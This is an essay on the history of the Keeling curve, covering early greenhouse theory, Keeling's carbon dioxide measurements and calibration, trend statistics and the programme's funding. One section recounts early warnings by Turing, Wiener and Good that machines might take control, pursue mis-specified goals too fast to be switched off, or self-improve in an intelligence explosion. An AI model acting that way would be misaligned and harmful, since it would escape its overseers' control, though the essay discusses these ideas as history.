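# The Keeling Curve and How a Measured Trend Makes a Distant Risk Credible

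## What makes a warning about a distant danger hard to believe

The Keeling curve is a record of the carbon dioxide level in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The chemist Charles David Keeling began it in 1958, and it has continued with little interruption. On a graph it is a jagged line that rises from year to year. The historian Spencer Weart (2018) describes in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* how it became the main emblem of global warming. When Keeling started, the idea that burning coal might warm the planet was more than sixty years old, and most scientists who had heard of it thought it was wrong.

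Around the same time, a few mathematicians gave a different warning, that thinking machines might escape human control. Both warnings were about harms that nobody had seen yet and that might be many lifetimes away, and both were based much more on argument than on measurement.

### What such a warning has to establish

A warning about a distant danger consists of four claims: something is changing, a causal mechanism links the change to the feared harm, the harm is large, and it will come within a time that matters to the people who would have to act. A listener who rejects any one of these can ignore the rest, and milder doubts compound. If someone gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A person can therefore find each claim likely and still reasonably think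 the conclusion is probably false.

A homeowner who suspects that the foundation is sinking, but cannot see it, might measure a crack in the wall instead. The width of the crack is a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks another that they cannot measure directly. If the owner writes down the width on the first of every month, the list is a time series, meaning repeated measurements of one quantity in order of date. Some months the figure goes down because the weather was damp or the ruler slipped. Variation unrelated to the trend is called noise. If the noise is about a millimetre and the crack widens by a tenth of a millimetre a month, the trend is hidden after three months but visible after two years.

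The mechanism here might be clay soil that dries and shrinks under one corner of the house, tilting the wall above it. If the owner draws a line through the two years of readings and extends it to the date when the front door will jam, that is extrapolation, which means continuing a trend beyond the dates measured. This is the least certain step, because the soil may stop drying. But an owner who has heard a surveyor explain the clay and has no readings is worse off. People were in roughly that position with carbon dioxide in 1958.

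### Carbon dioxide: a mechanism without a trusted trend

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as invisible infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb much of this radiation and send part of it back down, so the surface stays warmer than bare rock would be at the same distance from the Sun. Joseph Fourier outlined this greenhouse effect in the 1820s, and John Tyndall identified several of the gases in the laboratory in 1859. Weart explains that scientists took much longer to grasp that the thin upper air, where radiation escapes to space, sets the planet's temperature. More carbon dioxide moves the escape level higher, where the air is colder and radiates less. The surface and the air below then warm until the planet again sheds as much energy as it receives.

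The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), put numbers on the effect. ("Carbonic acid" was then the name for carbon dioxide.) Nobody had measured how the gas absorbs radiation from a body as cool as the Earth, and he could not afford the apparatus. He used the astronomer Samuel Langley's readings of infrared from the Moon instead. The Moon's rays had crossed different thicknesses of air on different nights, and from the differences he worked back to the absorption. He found that when carbon dioxide grows in geometric steps, temperature grows in nearly equal ones. Raising the gas to 1.5 times its level gave about 3.4°C. To get another 3.4°C it had to reach somewhere near 2.25 times, which is 1.5 × 1.5. In modern notation,

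ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀),

where C/C₀ is the new level of the gas divided by the old one and S is the warming for each doubling. His figures imply an S of a little under 6°C. Arrhenius was open about the limits of this: Langley's data did not reach far enough, and he told readers to regard the values for a doubling and beyond as "extrapolated".

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, not to warn anyone. His calculation suggested that the middle latitudes would be cold enough for an ice age if carbon dioxide fell to between 55 and 62 percent of its level at the time. The paper's discussion of coal came from a colleague, Arvid Högbom, who calculated that burning a year's production, about 500 million tons, would increase the carbon dioxide in the air by roughly a thousandth. Högbom thought the slow weathering of rocks removed about as much.

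If coal burning adds that thousandth every year and all of the gas stays in the air, the amount of carbon dioxide doubles in a thousand years. If coal burning grows by 3 per cent a year, the doubling takes about 115 years. Arrhenius at first assumed a steady rate. Weart puts Arrhenius's estimate for a doubling at about three thousand years, while the climate scientists Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, put it at one thousand. By 1908, with coal use climbing, Arrhenius was writing of a few centuries.

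Other scientists soon decided that the mechanism did not work. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported that when an assistant cut the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube by a third, the amount of infrared passing through it hardly changed. The gas already seemed to block all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference, and water vapour seemed to block the same parts of the spectrum. This reasoning treats the atmosphere as a single slab and ignores what happens in the upper layers, but it persisted for half a century. Weart quotes a statement in the American Meteorological Society's 1951 *Compendium of Meteorology*, a standard reference, that scientists had abandoned the theory.

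Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer and amateur meteorologist, was nearly alone in arguing that people were warming the world by adding carbon dioxide to the air. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide in fifty years, that three quarters of it was still in the air, and that it was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. He also gathered temperature records to show that warming was under way. Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* quotes his remark that few people would admit any human influence on "phenomena of so vast a scale".

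Archer and Pierrehumbert find that Callendar's figures for carbon dioxide were very close to those later measured in air bubbles in old ice, so he was right that the gas was rising. He was probably wrong to see its effect in the temperature record, since human influence on temperature did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Nobody in 1938 could have known which part of his case was right. Most meteorologists doubted that the gas had increased at all, because the old readings varied so widely. Giles Slocum reexamined them in 1955 and concluded that the question of a trend "remains an open subject". Callendar's *On the Amount of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1958) used thirty series of observations from 1866 to 1956. It proposed a level of 290 parts per million (ppm) for 1900, meaning 290 molecules of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of dry air, and found a rise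 since then that about matched the amount released by burning fuel. This was correct, but it relied on the same kind of distrusted data and disagreed with new evidence from radioactive carbon.

By then the mechanism was credible again. Better instruments had shown that the apparently solid bands of absorption were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the main lines of carbon dioxide did not overlap those of water vapour. In *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, the physicist Gilbert Plass (1956) calculated that doubling the gas would cause 3.6°C of warming, provided that nothing else affecting the radiation balance changed. Critics pointed out that this was a large proviso, since clouds and water vapour would certainly change. Still, after Plass nobody could use Ångström's tube experiment to dismiss the theory. Plass admitted in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*,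 published in American Scientist, that the theory had had "relatively few adherents" in recent years.

The sea holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air, and most experts expected it to absorb the extra carbon dioxide from industry. Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess studied this question in 1957. They tracked how carbon moves between air and water using carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that has long since decayed away in coal and oil. They found that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide enters the sea within about ten years and concluded, reassuringly, that the oceans must have absorbed most of what industry had released.

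But the paper also contains a paragraph that points the other way. Sea water is chemically buffered, so when its total carbon rises by 1 per cent, the pressure of carbon dioxide in it rises by about 10 per cent. If the air holds 10 per cent more of the gas, the surface water therefore needs only about 1 per cent more carbon to be in balance with it, and then takes up no more until deeper water replaces it. Weart reports in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) that this paragraph was an afterthought, taped onto the draft in Revelle's own copy. Few readers saw the point until two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959. They also assumed exponential industrial growth and forecast a rise of about 25 per cent in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000. Revelle had assumed constant emissions and expected a rise of no more than 40 per cent,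 spread over centuries.

Hardly anyone had claimed that warming would do much harm. Arrhenius and Callendar both thought a little warming would be welcome, and the chemist Walther Nernst had even considered setting fire to useless coal seams to cause it. Opinion was only starting to change. Time's *One Big Greenhouse*, from May 1956, describes melting icecaps flooding the coasts, but adds that Revelle "has not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe" and plans to keep watching and recording.

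Arrhenius, Callendar, and Revelle and Suess all tied their arguments to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which scientists could at least track over time. If the gas was building up, measurements had to show a rise, and a sceptic and a believer who trusted the same instrument could agree in advance on what would count as one.

### Machines: a large harm and nothing to read off

The warnings about machines described a harm that was clearly large. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control. In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. *Mocking AI Panic*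 (2015) quotes his description of it as "remote" but "not astronomically remote". A thousand years is also about how long it would have taken to double the air's carbon dioxide at the coal consumption of 1896, so a listener in 1951 had about as little reason to worry as a reader in 1896. The phrase "feeble powers" has no unit of measurement, and neither it nor the thousand-year range gave that listener anything to check in the meantime.

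Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a fuller account of how things might go wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

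Wiener then argues that machines act faster than people can follow, so even an operator with a working off switch may not learn in time that it is needed. He also argues that a machine pursues the purpose people gave it, which may be only a rough copy of the one they had in mind. In his everyday example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. In a grimmer one, a machine learns nuclear strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory, and wins by those rules at the cost of national survival.

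Wiener's account of the mechanism is careful, arguably more so than Callendar's sketch of the oceans. But the checkers result is a single reading, like one measurement of the crack, so it can't show a trend. Wiener reported that machines played chess at a fair amateur level and that some friends expected master play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make that forecast himself. He came closest to naming something to watch when he wrote that the level of reasoning at which the brain still beats the machine "may shift upwards and upwards". Tracking that level would have required a scale, and he thought it unsafe even to say exactly where the level stood.

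I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. The paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that appears in the longer quotation on Bookmate. Yet Good opens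 the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but that depends on how quickly the gains grow or shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose each generation brings a gain r times the size of the last. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and their total levels off at 1/(1 − r) times the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good assumes the second case, but in 1965 no machine had designed a better one, so he had no data from which to estimate r.

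He did commit himself on timing. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a much bolder forecast than Turing's millennium. But apart from some figures for the machine's size and cost, he described only a threshold, with no intermediate stages by which to measure progress. Someone checking the forecast in 1980 would have found no ultraintelligent machine, which both Good and a complete sceptic would have expected.

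## How Keeling measured carbon dioxide and showed that it was rising

Most meteorologists doubted the rise Callendar reported because they didn't trust the readings behind it. Chemists had published levels from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm in continental air and near the equator. At the 1950s rate of less than 1 ppm a year, carbon dioxide would have taken well over a century to rise by that much. Keeling, in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, recalled that people generally took the differences to be real. Kurt Buch of Finland, the best-known investigator of the subject, assigned ranges of 150 to 230 ppm to high arctic air, 310 to 345 to air over the north and middle Atlantic, and 320 to 370 to tropical air. If Buch was right, there was no single level that could rise, and nobody could look for a trend without a network of stations.

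### A steady number in clean air

In the mid-1950s Keeling was a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, studying how carbon moves between river water, limestone and air. He needed to measure carbon dioxide in the air accurately, but no instrument on the market was good enough. According to a history published by the American Institute of Physics, he found a 1916 paper describing a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure, and adapted the design.

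According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Simple but Ingenious Instrument Helped the World Measure Carbon Dioxide Levels*, the sampler carries a glass flask with a vacuum inside to a clean spot, holds their breath, walks at least ten feet into the wind and opens the valve. In the laboratory, Keeling passed the air through a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen, which froze the carbon dioxide but left the nitrogen and oxygen as gases that he could pump away. He then let the carbon dioxide warm up in a small vessel of known volume and measured its pressure with a column of mercury. At a given volume and temperature, pressure is proportional to the number of molecules, so he could compare the result with the original sample to calculate the share of carbon dioxide in the air. Each sample took more than an hour.

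*The Early Keeling Curve*, a history from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, reports that carbon dioxide at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, rose at night and returned to almost the same level every afternoon. Keeling found the same pattern in the rain forests of the Olympic peninsula and the mountain forests of Arizona. The mix of carbon isotopes in the night air showed that the extra gas came from plants. He found the rest of the explanation in a book on meteorology. At night the air near the ground is still and collects the gas that plants and soil give off, and by afternoon turbulence has mixed it into the much larger mass of air above. His afternoon samples were therefore close to the baseline, the level of a gas in well-mixed air away from local sources. Keeling put the baseline at about 315 ppm, though the Scripps history gives 310.

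Keeling then measured the air in places with hardly any plants, and got readings near 315 ppm on beaches, on bare mountains and over the ocean near the equator. In Yosemite in June 1955, his lowest reading in the forest was 316.2 ppm, and he got 315.9 ppm over barren ground a few miles away.

Meanwhile, a new Scandinavian network under Buch was getting the usual scattered readings, even though its samplers took care to work in open areas. Scientists were then planning the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most of the planners who heard Keeling's ideas thought the natural swings were so large that ordinary chemical analysis would always be accurate enough, so expensive instruments were unnecessary. This reasoning was circular if the chemical analysis itself had produced the swings. Keeling thought earlier chemists had trusted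 their methods too much and attributed the scatter to real variation in the air.

Keeling admitted that he had only a few hints that the carbon dioxide level was steady. The best was five days of measurements at 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains, during which the level hardly changed. But the hints were good evidence, because it would take a strange coincidence for any method to make variable air look steady on beaches, mountains and open sea alike, whereas a poor method can easily make steady air look variable. The Scandinavians eventually reached the same conclusion. Walter Bischof took charge of the Swedish measurements in 1959, noticed that samples from the ground and from aircraft disagreed, and began using an infrared instrument. The implausibly low values then disappeared from the Swedish data.

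### The analyser and its reference gases

Keeling wanted to measure carbon dioxide in the air continuously, which as far as he knew nobody had suggested before. The manometer was far too slow for this, so in early 1956 he proposed to Harry Wexler, research director of the US Weather Bureau, that they put a recording infrared analyser on Mauna Loa, where the Bureau was planning a larger observatory. Wexler took fifteen minutes to decide on the proposal.

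The analyser relied on carbon dioxide's absorption of infrared radiation, the property that makes it a greenhouse gas. Infrared radiation shines through a tube of air, and the more carbon dioxide the air contains, the less radiation reaches the far end. Industry used such analysers for work that did not need much accuracy. The manufacturer did not claim its model was accurate enough for Keeling's purpose, and Keeling had not been able to test one.

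An infrared analyser measures carbon dioxide by comparing one gas with another, so its readings can be no more accurate than the value assigned to the comparison gas. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) describes how the staff checked that value. Every 20 minutes the instrument switched from outside air to a cylinder of "working" gas for 10 minutes. The staff compared each working gas 20 or 30 times with longer-lasting standards at the observatory, and 30 times with similar standards at Scripps in California. They made some of the Scripps comparisons before the cylinder went to Hawaii and some after it came back, to detect any change in its contents. They also compared some of the Scripps standards at least 150 times with a special set of gases whose carbon dioxide they had measured with a mercury manometer, so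 every reading at Mauna Loa could be traced to those measurements. A single comparison had a typical error of about 0.3 ppm, and the mean for a day had an error of less than 0.1 ppm.

The group found an error that repeated measurements could not remove because it was the same every time. Their reference gases were carbon dioxide in pure nitrogen, but air also contains oxygen and argon, which change the analyser's response by almost 4 ppm. This and other corrections raised the levels in the early papers by about 3 ppm, which is why some accounts give the first Mauna Loa reading as 313 ppm, while later tables give about 316 ppm for the same month. An error like this shifts the whole curve but hardly affects its slope.

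A slow drift in the standards is more worrying because it looks like a trend on a graph. Manometer measurements showed that the Scripps reference gases had drifted by 0.06 ppm a year, which made the rise look too small. All the corrections together increased the estimated average rise for 1959 to 1971 from about 0.8 ppm a year to about 0.9. Bacastow and Keeling later reported in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Concentration and the Observed Airborne Fraction* that the drift had changed after 1974. Their correction formula adds about 0.13 ppm to the carbon dioxide level at the end of 1978, compared with a rise of about 5 ppm since the middle of 1974.

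### Throwing out the contaminated readings

Mauna Loa Observatory is about 3,400 metres up, on a lava flow with no vegetation nearby. Even so, the air there isn't always clean. On many nights the wind brings bursts of carbon dioxide from volcanic vents about 4 km up the slope. Around midday the carbon dioxide level often peaks as air from lower down brings gas from vegetation, soil and cars. In the afternoon the level dips because the rising air has passed over forests that absorb the gas. Most of the dips are about 1 ppm, and the largest are about 5 ppm.

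The observatory's own diesel generator was a source of carbon dioxide until 1967, when power from a transmission line replaced it. A paved road completed in 1969 brought more cars. During an open house in the first days of January 1971, visitors' cars produced unusually high midday peaks in the carbon dioxide readings. That March, the staff put a locked chain gate across the road, half a kilometre from the air intakes, and large peaks became much rarer.

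For the published averages, Keeling's group kept only periods when the carbon dioxide level stayed nearly constant for several hours, usually with the wind blowing down the mountain. They selected readings for steadiness, regardless of whether the level was high or low. They also recalculated the yearly averages for 1965 to 1971 from nearly all the data, leaving out only the 4 per cent or so with obvious signs of local contamination. The two averages differed by no more than about 0.2 ppm in any year, because the midday peaks and afternoon dips nearly cancelled out. The average rose by 6 ppm over those years with either method, so the selection did not produce the rise.

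### The first two years

When the equipment for Mauna Loa was ready, Keeling could not install it himself because Revelle, who had hired him at Scripps, wanted him to start the sampling from ships and aircraft first and would not sign his travel orders. Wexler eventually sent the meteorologist Ben Harlin, who set up the analyser with Jack Pales, the observatory's director. The first reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). This was within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told Harlin to expect, though Keeling later called the match an accident.

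In April the level was more than 1 ppm higher, and in May it was higher again. Then the power failed for several weeks. When the analyser came back on in July, the level had dropped below the March figure, and in late August it dropped further. More power cuts followed. Keeling began to fear that the readings would be "hopelessly erratic", which would have meant that Buch was right.

The level climbed steadily from November, and in 1959 it repeated the cycle, peaking in May and reaching a low in October. Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer, and the gas returns to the air in winter. Older European data had also shown a seasonal pattern of sorts, but it peaked in January, when smoke from winter fires tends to collect near the ground.

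Once Keeling knew about the cycle, he could compare each month with the same month a year earlier. These are the monthly averages for 1959 and 1960, in ppm, from the later table by Bacastow and Keeling, which uses the corrected scale:

| Month | 1959 | 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 315.62 | 316.62 | +1.00 |
| February | 316.59 | 317.16 | +0.57 |
| March | 316.94 | 317.90 | +0.96 |
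| April | 317.77 | 319.21 | +1.44 |
| May | 318.29 | 320.02 | +1.73 |
| June | 318.24 | 319.74 | +1.50 |
| July | 316.67 | 318.15 | +1.48 |
| August | 314.96 | 316.00 | +1.04 |
| September | 314.12 | 314.23 | +0.11 |
| October | 313.58 | 314.07 | +0.49 |
| November | 315.14 | 315.04 | −0.10 |
| December | 315.77 | 316.19 | +0.42 |

Carbon dioxide was higher in eleven of the twelve months of 1960 than in the same months a year earlier, and the average change across all twelve was +0.89 ppm. The level varies by 5 or 6 ppm within each year, several times the yearly rise, but it follows nearly the same pattern every year, so comparing the same months cancels out most of that variation.

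To separate the cycle from the trend over a longer period, Keeling and colleagues fitted the monthly averages with a curve of the form

X(t) = a₁ sin 2πt + a₂ cos 2πt + a₃ sin 4πt + a₄ cos 4πt + b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃t³,

where t is the time in years. The sine and cosine terms repeat every year and describe the seasons, and the other four terms describe the trend. Over fourteen years of data, the monthly averages typically differed from this curve by only 0.27 ppm. A twelve-month moving average, which removes the seasonal cycle without assuming any shape for the trend, gave much the same result.

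### The 1960 paper

Keeling published the first results in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1960). The data came from continuous analysers in Antarctica, Hawaii and California and from flasks filled at the South Pole, on Arctic ice floes, on a ship and in aircraft over the Pacific and Arctic. Carbon dioxide had a seasonal cycle at every northern location, and the cycle got larger towards the north. He could detect no cycle in the southern data. The carbon that came and went with the seasons had the same proportion of carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon, as land plants. Keeling concluded that land plants caused the cycle, and that it was missing in the south because fewer plants grow at those latitudes. He called this tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

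Wherever Keeling had more than a year of data, the average concentration was higher in the second year than in the first. He put the rise at about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, which had the longest record, and at 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year over the northern Pacific. Burning fuel would have added about 1.4 ppm a year if all of the carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. The South Pole figure therefore suggested that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing, contrary to what Revelle and Suess had concluded in 1957. Keeling warned against this interpretation because the seasonal exchange with plants was several times larger than the yearly rise, so a small change in the exchange from one year to the next could have hidden the effect of the oceans.

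His caution was justified, because the longer record gave a much lower rate. Bacastow and Keeling report a concentration at the South Pole of 315.39 ppm at the start of 1959 and 332.70 ppm at the start of 1978, an average rise of 0.91 ppm a year. Even for January 1958 to January 1960, the period that the 1960 paper mostly covered, their smoothed and corrected figures give a rise of only about 0.84 ppm a year. Keeling was right in 1960 that the level was rising, but his best-supported estimate of the rate was roughly 50% too high. The Mauna Loa data did not show until early 1962 that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fuel was staying in the air.

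### How long it takes to see a rise

Nobody had expected to measure the rise during the Geophysical Year. Revelle and others hoped at best for a reliable baseline that someone could compare with new measurements 10 or 20 years later, when the change would be large enough to stand out from local variation. That expectation was reasonable, but Keeling did not have to wait that long to detect the rise.

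Suppose that the level rises by 0.7 ppm a year, and that each yearly mean misses the trend line by a typical amount s, the noise. If someone fits a straight line to n yearly means, the standard error of its slope, meaning the typical error in the estimated yearly rise, is

s / √(n(n² − 1)/12).

By a common rule of thumb, a trend is convincing when it is at least twice its standard error. With noise of 10 ppm, that takes 22 yearly means, which cover 21 years from the first to the last. The square root is then about 29.8, the standard error is 10/29.8 = 0.34 ppm a year, and twice that is 0.67, just under the true rise. With noise of 0.3 ppm, three yearly means are enough. The square root is then √2, the standard error is 0.21, and twice that is 0.42. Two would not be enough, because twice the standard error would be 0.85.

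The two noise values are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the noise, s, is known, but three points are barely enough to estimate both the noise and the slope. It treats the years as independent, but slow and fast years tend to come in runs, so a real record needs to be longer than the formula suggests. The contrast between two decades and a few years would remain after correcting for these problems. In a long series, the time needed grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the noise, so reducing the noise to an eighth reduces the time needed to about a quarter.

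Revelle's plan was closer to two surveys than to a yearly series. If each survey has an error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × s. With carbon dioxide rising by 0.7 ppm a year and an error of 2.5 to 5 ppm in each survey, the rise would take about 10 to 20 years to reach twice that standard error, which happens to match Revelle's expectation.

### What occasional surveys would have missed

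Keeling's son Ralph now directs the carbon dioxide programme at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The institution's *Keeling Curve Lessons* makes the case for a continuous record, meaning a time series made with a consistent method and with gaps that are short compared with the changes it shows. If scientists had measured the gas only in field campaigns every decade or two, people could reasonably have wondered whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. *Keeling Curve Lessons* argues that with the complete record, these questions do not even come to mind.

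The Mauna Loa figures show how occasional surveys could mislead. A team that visited in May 1959 and again in October 1965 would have found monthly averages of 318.29 and 317.70 ppm, and might have reported a slight fall, although the yearly average had risen by about 4 ppm. A team that knew about the seasonal cycle would have returned in the same month, but the frequent readings of 1958 and 1959 were needed to establish that cycle. Frequent readings also help to catch mistakes. If an instrument starts reading 2 ppm too high, a continuous record shows a step in the familiar pattern, whereas two surveys ten years apart just show 2 ppm of extra rise.

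The argument for continuous measurement is weaker if "continuous" has to mean hourly. Most of the South Pole record comes from flasks, which staff filled only twice a month in the 1970s, and it shows the rise just as clearly. Accuracy, consistent calibration and regular visits seem to matter more than the number of readings. Even occasional surveys would eventually have settled whether carbon dioxide was rising, but decades later. Smithsonian magazine describes a flask filled at Mauna Loa with air containing 341.28 ppm of carbon dioxide in January 1982 and 421.36 ppm in June 2022. No plausible seasonal effect or calibration error could explain a difference of 80 ppm.

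### Connecting the curve to fuel

A rise in carbon dioxide does not by itself show what is causing it. To connect the rise to fossil fuel, scientists use the airborne fraction, the share of carbon dioxide emissions that stays in the air. Bacastow and Keeling calculated this fraction for fossil fuel emissions by dividing the observed increase at a station by the increase that would have occurred if all the carbon dioxide from fuel had stayed in a well-mixed atmosphere.

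From the start of 1959 to the start of 1978, the world produced fossil fuel containing about 72.8 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of that carbon had become carbon dioxide and stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide level would have risen by 34.29 ppm. The level actually rose by 18.80 ppm at Mauna Loa and 17.31 ppm at the South Pole. Dividing these rises by 34.29 gives airborne fractions of 0.548 and 0.505.

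People put nearly twice as much carbon dioxide into the air as accumulated there, so the oceans, plants and soils together must have been removing the gas. This makes it hard to attribute the rise to a natural source, such as a warming sea, because natural sinks would have had to remove even more than that source released. The difference between the two stations is also what one would expect from fuel burning, since people burn most fuel in the northern hemisphere and the gas takes time to mix into the south. At the start of 1959 the concentration at Mauna Loa was 0.41 ppm higher than at the South Pole. By the start of 1978, when the world was burning far more fuel, it was 1.90 ppm higher.

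The shape of the curve is further evidence that burning fuel caused the rise. Scripps Institution of Oceanography matched the record by assuming that 57 per cent of fuel emissions stay in the air. It chose that number to fit the two ends of the curve, so only the match between the ends counts as evidence. There, the calculated curve bends in the same way as the measured one, rising more slowly at first and faster later, as fuel use did. A cause unrelated to fuel could have matched that bend only by luck.

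Bacastow and Keeling note that the airborne fraction stays steady only if emissions grow exponentially and the oceans and plants keep responding in proportion. Their calculation leaves out carbon dioxide from land vegetation, which may have been a large source over the previous century. If so, the share of all emissions that stayed in the air was lower than their figures. The fraction also varies a good deal from year to year, partly with the Southern Oscillation. This shift in air pressure across the Pacific accompanies El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

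### A second record, and the level in 2026

In the early 1960s the rise at Mauna Loa seemed to slow down. Keeling and colleagues could not be sure the slowdown was real, because their record had a break in 1964 and nobody else in the northern hemisphere had a record that could settle it. The South Pole data showed a similar slowdown, but those measurements depended on the same Scripps reference gases.

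The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa independently of Scripps since May 1974, according to NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*. If one institution's standards drift, the two records gradually diverge, and researchers can look for the fault. For May 2026, UC San Diego reports monthly averages of 432.0 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 ppm from NOAA, both 1.8 ppm higher than a year earlier. Stations elsewhere are still necessary because a local influence on Mauna Loa could affect both instruments. Scripps has sampling sites from the Arctic to Antarctica, and Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Atmospheric CO2* reports that its programme also collects flasks of air at Mauna Loa as a backup to the analyser there.

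In November 2022 the volcano erupted, and lava buried more than a mile of the road to the observatory. NOAA lists measurements at the observatory as suspended from 29 November. Both institutions moved temporarily to Maunakea, another high volcano about 21 miles to the north, and the published series uses NOAA's readings from there for December 2022 to 4 July 2023. NOAA staff then flew in by helicopter and installed solar panels and batteries to restart the original site. Road access returned in 2026. The change of site makes the record slightly less consistent, because about seven months of readings came from a different mountain. However, that is a short part of a 68-year record, and at recent rates carbon dioxide rises by only 1 or 2 ppm in seven months.

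Carbon dioxide averaged 431.44 ppm in June 2026, up from 429.61 ppm in June 2025. The May 2026 peak was about 114 ppm higher than the May 1959 peak. After the usual summer decline, the daily average on 19 November was 429.2 ppm, 2.6 ppm more than a year earlier, according to NOAA data reported in ECOticias' *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026). The Met Office, in its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, expects an unprecedented El Niño to push the next rise towards record levels.

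## Who paid for the record, and how often it nearly stopped

The Mauna Loa record is 68 years old, but Charles David Keeling and later his son Ralph paid for most of it with a series of short grants. The money nearly ran out in the first year and has nearly run out several times since.

### Money meant for other things

The first grants had little to do with climate. In 1954 Keeling's supervisor in California, Samuel Epstein, asked the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation to pay for a survey of carbon dioxide around the state. Car and oil companies had set up the foundation a year earlier to study Los Angeles smog. Epstein's application mentioned that a change in carbon dioxide might affect the climate, but according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), this probably made no difference to the decision. Keeling also drew on a contract from the Atomic Energy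 Commission, which was interested in isotopes in the air because of its bomb tests.

The International Geophysical Year brought in much more money, partly because governments hoped for data of military value. Greenhouse gases were a low priority, but Wexler still found funds for infrared analysers, and Scripps bought four. The armed forces helped with road-building on Mauna Loa and with transport and supplies in Antarctica.

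By November 1958 the Geophysical Year money had run so low that the carbon dioxide measurements would have had to stop. Suess, who had written the 1957 paper on the oceans with Revelle, asked Revelle to transfer about $10,000 from his own carbon-14 research to Keeling's programme. He planned to replace it with money from the Atomic Energy Commission. Agencies then gave scientists more freedom than they do now over how they spent grants, so a letter between colleagues was enough to transfer the money.

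Suess wrote that the programme should continue "under all circumstances", although it had few results so far. The Mauna Loa analyser was eight months old and had lost weeks of data to power cuts, and Keeling had recently feared that its readings would be erratic. The first full year of Antarctic data contained only a hint of a rise. Suess had no curve to cite yet, so he was backing the research question and Keeling himself.

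Keeling had meanwhile applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for basic research. The NSF's budget was growing, partly because the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Americans, and the agency eventually gave him enough money to continue.

### The cuts of 1963 and 1964

Congress cut the federal budget just as the data were starting to look solid. The Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not directly help forecasting. At the end of 1963, Keeling gave up the continuous analyser at the South Pole, partly because of its cost, and relied on flasks there instead. At one point the staff on Mauna Loa heard that their observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed about $100,000 a year, and Keeling and his allies barely got enough of it from the NSF.

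The record has a gap in early 1964, and accounts differ about the reason. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography states that the programme shut down temporarily after Congress ordered budget cuts, and that it would have ended if Keeling had not pushed hard to save it. In *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory*, Keeling blames disruptions while the observatory was threatened with closure. In *Earth monitoring*, the geochemist Euan Nisbet (2007) also attributes the gap to underfunding. But the American Institute of Physics reports that the analyser broke down in the spring of 1964 despite the staff's long hours, and that Keeling then used the breakdown to argue for money to hire a full-time technician.

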